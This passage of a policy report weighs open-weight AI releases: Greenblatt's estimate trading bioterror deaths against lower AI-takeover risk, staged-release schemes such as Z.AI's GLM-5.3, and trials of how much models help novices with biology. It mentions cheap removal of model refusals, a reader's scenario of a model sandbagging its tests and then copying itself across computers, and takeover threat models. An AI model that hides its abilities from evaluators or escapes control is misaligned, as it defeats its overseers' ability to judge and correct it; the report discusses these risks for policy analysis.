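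The campaign succeeded, at least at first. The administration backed away from restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that the government's new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National cyber director Sean Cairncross argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The exemption went further than the letter's signatories had asked, since they had called for more evaluation of models.

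### How Greenblatt reaches 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt argues for release without assuming that defenders will keep up. His June 2025 essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, begins by estimating the damage from release at about 100,000 expected deaths a year. He compares open models with well-protected closed ones of the same ability, so the estimate excludes harm that would happen even if the weights stayed closed.

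Greenblatt estimates the added yearly chance of a pandemic at somewhat above 0.1 percent. He says this depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and that he understands his estimate to be similar to those of relevant experts. He does not derive it from a count of attackers or from laboratory results.

He also considers the possibility that a few early attacks using AI would get enough publicity to inspire others, as mass shootings in the United States have done. Attempts would then become more common just as models made each one more likely to succeed. This is one reason he expects rare, very large events to account for most of the deaths. Another is that pandemics vary enormously in size.

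One reader estimated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. For the population of 2025, that comes to about 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's 100,000 would be an increase of roughly 4 percent. The reader did not know whether that was too low or too high. Greenblatt's estimate is large in absolute terms but modest compared with the natural risk. Another reader thought that 0.1 percent was too low.

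The decision was already close when Greenblatt wrote. He thought it plausible that some models then on sale had the capability, and gave OpenAI's o3 perhaps a 35 percent chance of exceeding the companies' thresholds if testers drew out its full ability.

### How open weights could reduce a larger risk

Greenblatt accepts that toll because he thinks open weights lower the chance of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30 percent. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work escape human control, perhaps killing most or all people.

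Part of the benefit would come from safety research outside the AI companies. A researcher with the weights can retrain the model in any way, study a version that never refuses, and inspect its internal calculations as it produces an answer. A chat window or an ordinary API allows little of this. Greenblatt thinks safety research benefits somewhat more from access to the weights than other AI research does.

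The rest would come from public awareness. People who can use and study capable models themselves are more likely to understand what AI can do and to take its risks seriously. Greenblatt thinks this would also help against other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

Open weights could also increase the risk of takeover, because they help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. More speculatively, they might slow progress by taking revenue from the largest companies and so reducing investment. He thinks the overall effect is probably good but says he won't fully justify this, because it depends on difficult questions about how much the extra research and awareness are worth.

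He does not say how much open weights would have to lower the risk, but his other figures imply that it needn't be much. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average across the possible outcomes, which is about 1.6 billion people. Ten years of open weights at 100,000 deaths a year would cost a million lives. Open weights would save as many as they cost if they reduced the larger toll by one part in 1,600:

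**1,000,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 0.0625%**

If deaths fall in proportion to the chance of takeover, that would mean lowering the chance from 30 percent to about 29.98 percent.

This explains how someone can expect so many deaths and still favour release, but the conclusion is fragile. No experiment could detect a change of 0.02 percentage points, and if open weights raised the risk by that much instead, they would cause another million deaths. The case depends almost entirely on whether open weights lower or raise the risk, and Greenblatt's answer is a judgement about research and politics. People who think takeover very unlikely have even less reason to accept the case. Greenblatt says that if he expected the world to handle future AI risks reasonably well, accepting these deaths probably wouldn't make sense.

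### Why he would not campaign on either side

Greenblatt won't advocate for such releases, partly because the benefit is so uncertain and partly because he thinks advocates could achieve more by working on other things. He counts activities such as lobbying, writing opinion pieces and organising AI company employees as advocacy, but not merely saying that something is bad.

Greenblatt thinks people mainly concerned about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, shouldn't campaign against these releases either. By their own standards, the releases probably do more good than harm. Open models are also popular in several influential groups, so a campaign would use up goodwill that safety advocates need for more important disputes. Some people reply that opposing release early would set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. Greenblatt is unconvinced,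 because advocates would be starting a large fight over a demand they only half believed in, for a fairly small gain.

However, Greenblatt says that a company would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive action" if it released a model with a reasonable chance of being past the threshold, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He says a company that does release such a model should at least remove virology data from its training material and publicly support better screening of DNA orders. He would find it unacceptable for a company not to test properly for the danger. He also wants outsiders to hold companies to their published safety policies and to object when a company misleads people about its models.

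Like supporters of a tripwire, he would keep the tests, the publication of results and the pressure on companies to honour their own commitments. He disagrees with them about whether a model that reaches the novice threshold should always stay closed.

### Where his verdict reverses

Greenblatt would, however, expect more harm than good from publishing models that significantly speed up AI research and, more tentatively, those that speed up research on new biological weapons. For AI research, he suggests setting the threshold at models that make algorithms improve perhaps 1.5 times as fast. Publishing such a model would spread the ability to build the systems he fears most. He would also expect net harm from publishing a model that can copy itself, keep those copies running and adapt, all without human help.

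He would also oppose a release that revealed important training methods competitors did not already know. But if researchers solved the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, he might decide that even highly capable open models were good, depending on the danger from biological weapons at the time.

The capability that reverses his verdict can therefore appear in a model for reasons unrelated to biology. A developer that tested only for help with weapons would not notice that its model could speed up AI research or keep itself running. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments would be somewhat unlikely to publish such powerful models on purpose, though he noted that they might underestimate a model's abilities. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a year later makes that guess look less reliable.

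### Objections from readers

The reader who wanted only the largest models kept closed pointed out that safety researchers mostly used open models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, and that models this small would reach the dangerous level later than larger ones. The reader also thought a developer could remove biology from a small model's training data without losing many customers, because people who want broad knowledge choose a larger model.

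Commenters replied that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that they would probably use larger ones in time, and that models of this size could come fairly close to the best available. Greenblatt thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would make almost no difference, and some chance that they would be very important. That is a large concession, because his argument needs a benefit to set against the deaths, and there would be none if the releases made no difference to takeover.

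Another objection was that terrorists rarely try to kill as many people as they can. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for plots that would do great damage with few resources. It drew many entries, yet nobody seems to carry out such attacks. Transformer similarly notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 biology doctorates a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Greenblatt agreed that there are few would-be bioterrorists and that this greatly reduces the risk, but he answered that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. For example, three attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would give a probability of about 0.3 percent a year.

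Another reader worried that a powerful model might deliberately perform badly in its developer's tests, which is known as sandbagging, and then copy itself from computer to computer once the developer had published it. The developer would then have released a model past Greenblatt's higher threshold without knowing it. One commenter also thought that some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that the public would trust them after something went wrong. Greenblatt's narrow definition of advocacy allows this.

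### Waiting for a warning

In August 2026, Alexander described himself as neutral. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run, but would rather wait for this to become clear than spend effort and political capital on a ban now. He also values what people would lose under a ban, which is owning a model that no company can restrict or take away.

He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. Advocates should therefore demand early action only where it would be too late to act after a first, smaller disaster. He thinks AI takeover meets this condition because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Hacking doesn't, because governments would step in after criminals had done billions of dollars of damage.

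Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening than hacking but puts the two in the same category. The median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up well. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would panic and ban everything.

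The median is a poor measure of the danger that worries Greenblatt. By his figures, too, most years would have no deaths from a pandemic of this kind, but in a rare year one would kill millions. Unlike an improved anthrax letter, a contagious virus could cause a catastrophe the first time an attack works, with no smaller one before it.

Alexander recognises that AI might improve so quickly, and attacks be so rare, that no warning comes in time. If attacks that would serve as a warning come at an average rate of r a year, and the danger takes T years to grow from slight to extreme, the chance of no warning is e^(−rT). When T is one year, that chance is about 61 percent with one such attack every two years, and about 5 percent with three a year. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters that Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. He also thinks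 that hacking alone would alarm the public enough.

Another weakness of a late ban, which he does not address, is that it could not remove models already on people's computers, including the one the attacker used. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models that are public by the first warning are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI, which could be difficult when no company has a record of the conversations.

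Alexander accepts that safety advocates can support a policy that is good for other reasons and only incidentally damages open models, as long as they admit the damage. A requirement to test every highly capable model might qualify. The damage from a rule against publishing the weights after a failed test would be harder to call incidental, since the rule's purpose is to keep them private.

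## The case for staged and restricted release

Alexander compares banning open weights now with banning them after the first disaster. Other writers argue that a developer can open a model by degrees, so it need not be either public or closed. Tse and colleagues argue that the question is often which release channel suits a model, not whether to release it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) agree, and would let a model become more open only as far as its developer can show that this is safe.

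### Between closed and public

The table lists the options from least to most open.

| Option | How it works | Control the developer keeps | What users lose compared with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Users send requests to the developer's or a licensed host's machines | Filters, monitoring, bans and the power to withdraw the model | Offline use, privacy for sensitive data, free retraining, study of the model's internals |
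| Structured access | Vetted researchers and auditors study or retrain the model on machines that the developer or a trusted host controls | The weights, a record of the work and the power to end it | Independence from the developer; people outside the programme have only the hosted service |
| Gated download | Approved users receive a copy of the weights | The choice of recipients and any contract with them | Access for everyone without approval |
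| Staged release | Vetted testers come first, then hosted customers, and the public gets the weights last | Everything until the last step, then almost nothing | Time |
| Full publication | Anyone can download the weights | A licence that is hard to enforce | Nothing |

Developers lose the most control when they move from structured access to gated download. With structured access, researchers can experiment with a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and keep their results without receiving the weights. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use them without the developer's knowledge and pass them on. That independence matters to a hospital with confidential records, or to a researcher who wants to criticise the developer.

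Staged release is a route through the other options, and its value depends on whether the developer is prepared to stop before the end.

### Openness in proportion to safety

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expect open access to remain appropriate for most models. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would let only credentialed researchers download it. They cite as precedents the UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data, which check who applicants are and hold them to security standards. A larger group could experiment with the model in sandboxes. If no level of restricted access makes a model safe, it would stay closed, and they accept that most of the world might then have no access to it.

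Supporters of staged release would have several governments' AI safety institutes set the thresholds, working with specialists in fields such as chemistry and biology. A developer could submit a safety case, which makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. Supporters point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for expert advice, since it regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. If the evidence is secret, an institute could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and turn their findings into guidance that reveals no dangerous details.

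The scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that the risks are manageable, so an inconclusive test would keep a model in a restricted tier. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter want restrictions tied to demonstrated harms, so under their approach the developer could publish the weights after the same test. *Beyond the Binary* does not supply the thresholds that would determine how long a model stayed restricted.

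### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that somebody has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and keeps a channel open for reports of problems.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with protections by the developer and the sites that host models. The developer may release in stages, give vetted researchers structured access, restrict the model to specific uses, or offer it through a hosted service while it decides about the weights.
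- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line in an area such as biology. The developer suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again.

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced team could get out of the weights. A model enters the red zone when its danger exceeds society's ability to withstand it, so stronger defences could move the same model out of that zone. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement and do not assign the factors scores or relative importance. They expect developers with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model.

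A model's risk classification can change. Developers should try to reduce the model's risk and then reassess it. They should also repeat the relevant tests after a significant change to its training, tools or method of release, and check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because the hosted-service protections that make the risk tolerable end when the developer publishes the weights. The developer should therefore publish a yellow model's weights only if it has removed the dangerous ability, new tests show less danger than it feared, or society has become better defended.

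Sometimes a developer will discover that a model is red only after releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues say the response must then shift to the "ecosystem", meaning everyone else who hosts, adapts or uses the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope could check who downloads it. Developers could share warnings and treat abuse of similar closed services as a clue to what people are doing with private copies. But use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version, and the law has not settled who is responsible if that version causes harm.

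These steps could keep a casual newcomer from finding the model, but they would not affect copies already on private computers. The useful response to a biological risk after release is therefore mostly outside AI, in DNA screening and outbreak detection.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI tried a staged release before it published this framework with Concordia AI. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

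Z.AI writes in the framework that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and offered a hosted service, and it published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms that the weights came out after about two weeks.

The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. He has an interest in the matter, since his employer wrote the framework with Z.AI. OpenAI, an American company, had delayed its own open-weight model a year earlier, in July 2025, also citing safety.

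Z.AI's stated concern was hacking, and its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), includes results from three tests of hacking ability but none from tests of biology or chemistry. The company may have run such tests without publishing them, but the release is no evidence that it would delay a model over weapons risk. The card also doesn't say what the partners found during the two weeks of safety work or what result would have stopped publication. Z.AI announced the approximate release date before that work was finished, so the timing seems to have depended more on a schedule than on the results.

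The two weeks gave maintainers who heard about a flaw in their software in time a chance to repair it before everyone had the weights. Z.AI worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, and the model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But two weeks is not long to fix more than a thousand flaws of medium or high severity, and many users install updates late.

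Z.AI also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions of GLM-5.3 for verified users. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for their closed models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, notes that theirs are permanent, while Z.AI's guardrails were temporary. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, writes that by 1 October Anthropic had reported that the model's refusals could be weakened while it kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic is a competitor, but its finding agrees with Z.AI's warning.

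The one remaining control is in the licence, which requires a security review by Z.AI for companies that sell access to the model and whose revenue exceeds a threshold. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives that threshold as $10 billion over twelve months. The requirement covers a few of the world's largest cloud businesses, which have legal and reputational reasons to be careful, but it doesn't apply to someone who runs the model privately.

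Staged release is also difficult because others can further train any weights already published. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains come from further training. That training raised its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Z.AI writes that the ability grew faster than it expected. Another team with enough skill, data and computing power might have developed similar abilities from the older weights, even if Z.AI had withheld the new ones. An early release can therefore give others a way to develop some of a later model's dangerous abilities, which is a reason to test what further training could bring out before publishing any weights.

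### Meta's rules and releases

Meta published a safety framework for dangerous models but disclosed little about how it applied the framework. In 2025 it released Llama 4, then its most advanced series, with open weights. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of those models against the framework, so outsiders could not check whether Llama 4 met it. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing such an assessment.

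Meta's licences have not been much of a barrier either. They prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly built a military tool on one of its open models. Özcan and colleagues take this as evidence that legal conditions offer little practical security once a model is published. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in the second version of its scaling framework that methods for monitoring open models after release remain underdeveloped.

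Z.AI told the public more about the timing of its release than Meta did with Llama 4, because it named a danger and delayed releasing the weights. To judge either company's decision, outsiders would need a stated limit and a published result to compare with it, and neither company provided both.

### Can gated weights stay gated?

In early 2023, before it turned to open releases, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum. That model was far too weak to be dangerous, but a leak of a stronger one would be just as permanent.

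The risk grows with the number of recipients. So does the chance that one of them will find a flaw the developer missed, which is a large part of the reason for admitting them. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing something, the chance that at least one does it is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

As an invented example, suppose each person with access has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw and a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, on purpose or through poor security.

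| People with a copy | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance that someone leaks the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

If 100 people were given gated access to download the model, they would very likely find the flaw, but the model would more likely than not leak. In a sandbox, the same 100 people could look for the flaw without holding a copy, which would remove most of the leak risk. This supports Özcan and colleagues' proposal to give downloads to a few trusted researchers and sandbox access to a larger group.

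A fingerprint in each recipient's copy might make people more careful with it, but tracing a leak can't bring the weights back.

### What a delay is for

Critics can also object that staging only postpones an irreversible step. If the developer always publishes the weights in the end, an attacker gets the same model a little later.

Staged release lets a developer learn things that could change its decision to publish the weights. Testers may find a danger that the developer missed. While the developer hosts the model, it can see what people ask for and correct mistakes for all users at once. This argument works only if the developer hasn't already promised to publish.

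Even then, a developer that saw no weapons-related requests during two weeks of hosted access would learn something about impatient or careless users but very little about patient ones. Anyone planning an attack knows that the company may be reading their requests, and if the release date for the weights is public, their safest course is to wait for it.

How long a delay needs to be also depends on the danger. In computer security, a maintainer can sometimes repair a flaw in days, so a short head start helps. Defences against a pandemic virus take years to build, so a two-week delay would accomplish almost nothing. A staged release for biology would have to wait until particular defences were in place.

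### Who decides who is trusted

Every option between a hosted service open to all and full publication requires someone to decide who gets more access. Z.AI picked its own launch partners, even though it presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to a few closed companies controlling defensive tools. A developer that chooses its own examiners can leave out its critics, and researchers who hope to be chosen again have a reason to soften their criticism.

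Özcan and colleagues would give safety institutes the leading role in setting standards, which would make a company's choices easier to challenge. They admit that the institutes have different priorities. The British institute concentrates on frontier safety, while Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications. The American institute's future was uncertain when they wrote. They want the institutes to agree on common standards because people can download an open model in any country.

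Credentials are also an imperfect test of intent. The users in the biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were working scientists, and some of them might well have passed a check of their qualifications. A strict check would tend to exclude small laboratories, researchers in poorer countries and people without a university post, who are among those that open weights help most. Vetting suits the tripwire better than it suits most dangers, because the people it has to stop lack expertise and would find it hard to pose as virologists with a laboratory and an employer who can vouch for them.

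Sandboxes and verified downloads also need continuing money, staff and monitoring, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. They say that developers committed to openness should be ready to provide these. A large company can do that, but a small developer may find it cheaper to publish the weights or keep them private, so these intermediate options might exist only where a government or a shared institution runs them.

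## How much a capable model helps a novice build a weapon

Restricting a release, in stages or altogether, is justified only if the model would give an attacker substantial help. It would be far too dangerous to test this directly by asking novices to make a dangerous pathogen, some with the model and some with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that rules often prohibit such testing and that much of the key evidence about attackers and the technical difficulties they face is confidential. Researchers have instead studied written attack plans, difficult questions about virology, and harmless laboratory work.

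### Early studies of planning

In a study for the research organisation RAND, 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning an attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 to 9.

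The teams with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan good enough to carry out. One model refused many questions, and the other gave answers that its users had to check. The result is limited evidence about open-weight models, because users could remove the refusals. An extra team skilled at getting round refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, but Mouton and colleagues attributed the biology in that plan mainly to careful reading of published papers.

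The researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of 2023. But the study was small, and the teams' skills seemed to matter more than access to a model. The published figures imply a 95 percent range for the effect of model access from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Walsh (2024) wrote that the findings of this study and another early one "should not be considered conclusive".

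In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues looked at open weights in particular. They asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, to pose as terrorists seeking a dangerous virus. The participants questioned Meta's Llama 2 and a version of it with the refusals removed. The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the modified one almost always tried to help. Within one to three hours, nobody got all the necessary information, but one participant came very close. Removing the refusals cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model.

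The study by Gopal and colleagues showed how cheaply someone could remove the model's refusals, but not how much the model helped. It had no comparison group that used only the internet. The researchers also drew up their checklist of necessary information from public sources, so participants might have learned just as much with a search engine. Their warning about future models was an extrapolation.

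In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the information available from public models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access alone. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but nearly all of that evidence came from studies that involved no laboratory work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that gave some beginners OpenAI's o1 model and others only the internet, but it was too small to produce a statistically significant result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In the first group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading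 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked.

The participants worked in a stocked laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no training in the laboratory work. The researchers gave them goals without instructions, and they had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

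| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Two of the ranges end at 2.62, but they measure different things. The range in the first row is based on the number of people who finished the core tasks. The estimate in the last row comes from a statistical analysis that Hong and colleagues added after the trial, which combined results from all five tasks to make up for the small number of successes. According to that analysis, the probability that the models helped at all is about 86 percent.

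Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop models like those in the trial. The researchers say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main test before the participants started work, which made it harder to choose a convenient measure afterwards.

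### What the trial can exclude

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial was much less sensitive than they intended. They calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

In this trial, the models probably did not increase participants' chance of success on a typical task more than 2.6-fold, but they could have doubled it or slightly reduced it. Amodei said that models in mid-2025 were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas. If he meant laboratory work by novices, the trial is compatible with a doubling but probably not a tripling.

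Karnofsky's tripwire depends instead on whether a person with the model has a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 percent. Four completions out of 77 are consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 13 percent, so the trial can't show whether these novices' chance of success was above or below 10 percent, even on this harmless stand-in task.

A real weapons project would also be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only 156 hours, while Karnofsky imagines someone who works for perhaps six months and could also get better at questioning the model.

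Calculating the danger requires knowing an untrained attacker's chance of success without AI, which nobody has measured. Even a precise uplift ratio is not enough, because the added deaths depend on the absolute increase in that chance. A 1.4-fold uplift adds 0.4 in a million if the original chance is one in a million, but 0.4 in a hundred if it is one in a hundred.

The trial is also out of date. GPT-5 became available to the participants only on day 28, and none of them used a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about a stronger model that someone might publish now.

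### Virology questions

Models do far better on written tests than the laboratory trial might suggest. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve practical problems that arise in virology experiments. A leading reasoning model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialities, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means done on a computer.)

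Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this ability. They gave 57 people sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Some could consult several leading models, and the others had only the internet. After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers' figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds.

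On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices with only the internet and 22.2 percent for experts without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison between the two groups of novices is more informative. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with models did not indicate that safeguards had been hard to overcome.

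In one long design task, the models made no clear difference: the internet-only group scored 58 percent and the group with models scored 53 percent. All the participants had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the usual advantage of having a model. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding and explaining the right literature, so they will give less help to an attacker who has already found it.

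Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model that answers written questions well may not help a beginner succeed in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. Beginners also struggle to recognise a wrong answer. In the Zhang study, too, the models working alone usually scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best advice the models could give.

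AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could quickly close part of this gap by doing some of the work that novices now do badly. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise its users need. But the study covered only these first steps, and a person would still have to do the laboratory work.

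### What developers have found

Zhang and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably improved novices' performance on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. The results contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants, so even a large difference in performance could depend on a few people.

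By 2026 Anthropic's assessments had become more worrying. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's risk assessment, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" the novice threshold for known weapons. The summary also says Anthropic considers the resulting catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Both can be true because a model can significantly help someone who would still probably fail, and few people try. Guerra was more reassuring in August 2026, telling Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

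In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are a different group from novices. People with training and a laboratory can judge and test a model's advice, so they may gain more from it than novices do. The finding shows that models can be useful in serious weapons work, but not that they can replace the training a novice lacks.

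Anthropic's September report on misuse similarly said that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, the company said, "we cannot make that same assurance" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). This is not a definite finding that current models can give such help.

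The five biology cases in that report show that working scientists found Claude useful for research that could also support weapons. Anthropic said the cases "provide evidence of capability" but cannot demonstrate that anyone would use it to develop weapons, CBS News reports. None involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" and described the activity as state-sponsored, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Because the cases concern experts with institutional support, they provide little evidence about whether an amateur with the same model could make anything.

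### Can words teach laboratory skill?

Much of the disagreement over how much a model helps novices is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy without being able to list every sign. If people can learn such skills only by practicing beside an expert, a chatbot's advice will not help a beginner much.

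Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND reject this reassurance in a 2025 paper that *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can explain many of them. They think companies underestimate the danger by assuming that some essential skill can never be explained. They also think the leading models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help.

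Brent and McKelvey's main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training. He taught himself difficult chemical work from the internet and built a bomb, making choices and solving problems that his written sources didn't cover. They say this work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that a persistent amateur can sometimes learn practical skills without a teacher. But it is one success chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many similar people fail. He also succeeded without a language model. If the internet can already teach these skills, the barrier is lower than sceptics believe, but a model may also add less to what an attacker could already do.

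Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't fully support either position. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit skill. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models failed partly because they got facts wrong. A more accurate model could correct those mistakes, since they concerned knowledge that people can write down. The participants' preference for YouTube suggests that demonstrations teach some manual skills better than text. Hands-on skill therefore looks like a barrier, but a weaker one than many experts had assumed, and progress in AI could weaken it further.

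### Materials, delivery and other defences

Guerra points out that a well-informed attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database that records 36 attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, about 0.017 percent of the 209,706 total. Those 36 attacks killed about nine people altogether.

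Some sceptics conclude that better advice makes little difference because the main obstacle is getting materials and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, responds that automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to obtain, and that knowledge can help an attacker get round controls on materials. It adds that a better-informed attacker might choose a more dangerous agent, which would increase expected deaths even if the chance of success stayed the same.

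A simple calculation shows what the bottleneck argument gets right. Suppose that an attack has five stages, that each succeeds independently, and that the attacker has a 30 percent chance at each. The overall chance is

**0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%**

The figures in this table are invented, except that the 1.42-fold increase borrows the trial's estimate for a typical task.

| Situation | Overall chance of success |
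|---|---|
| No model | 0.24% |
| Model raises the chance at the planning stage from 30% to 90% | 0.73% |
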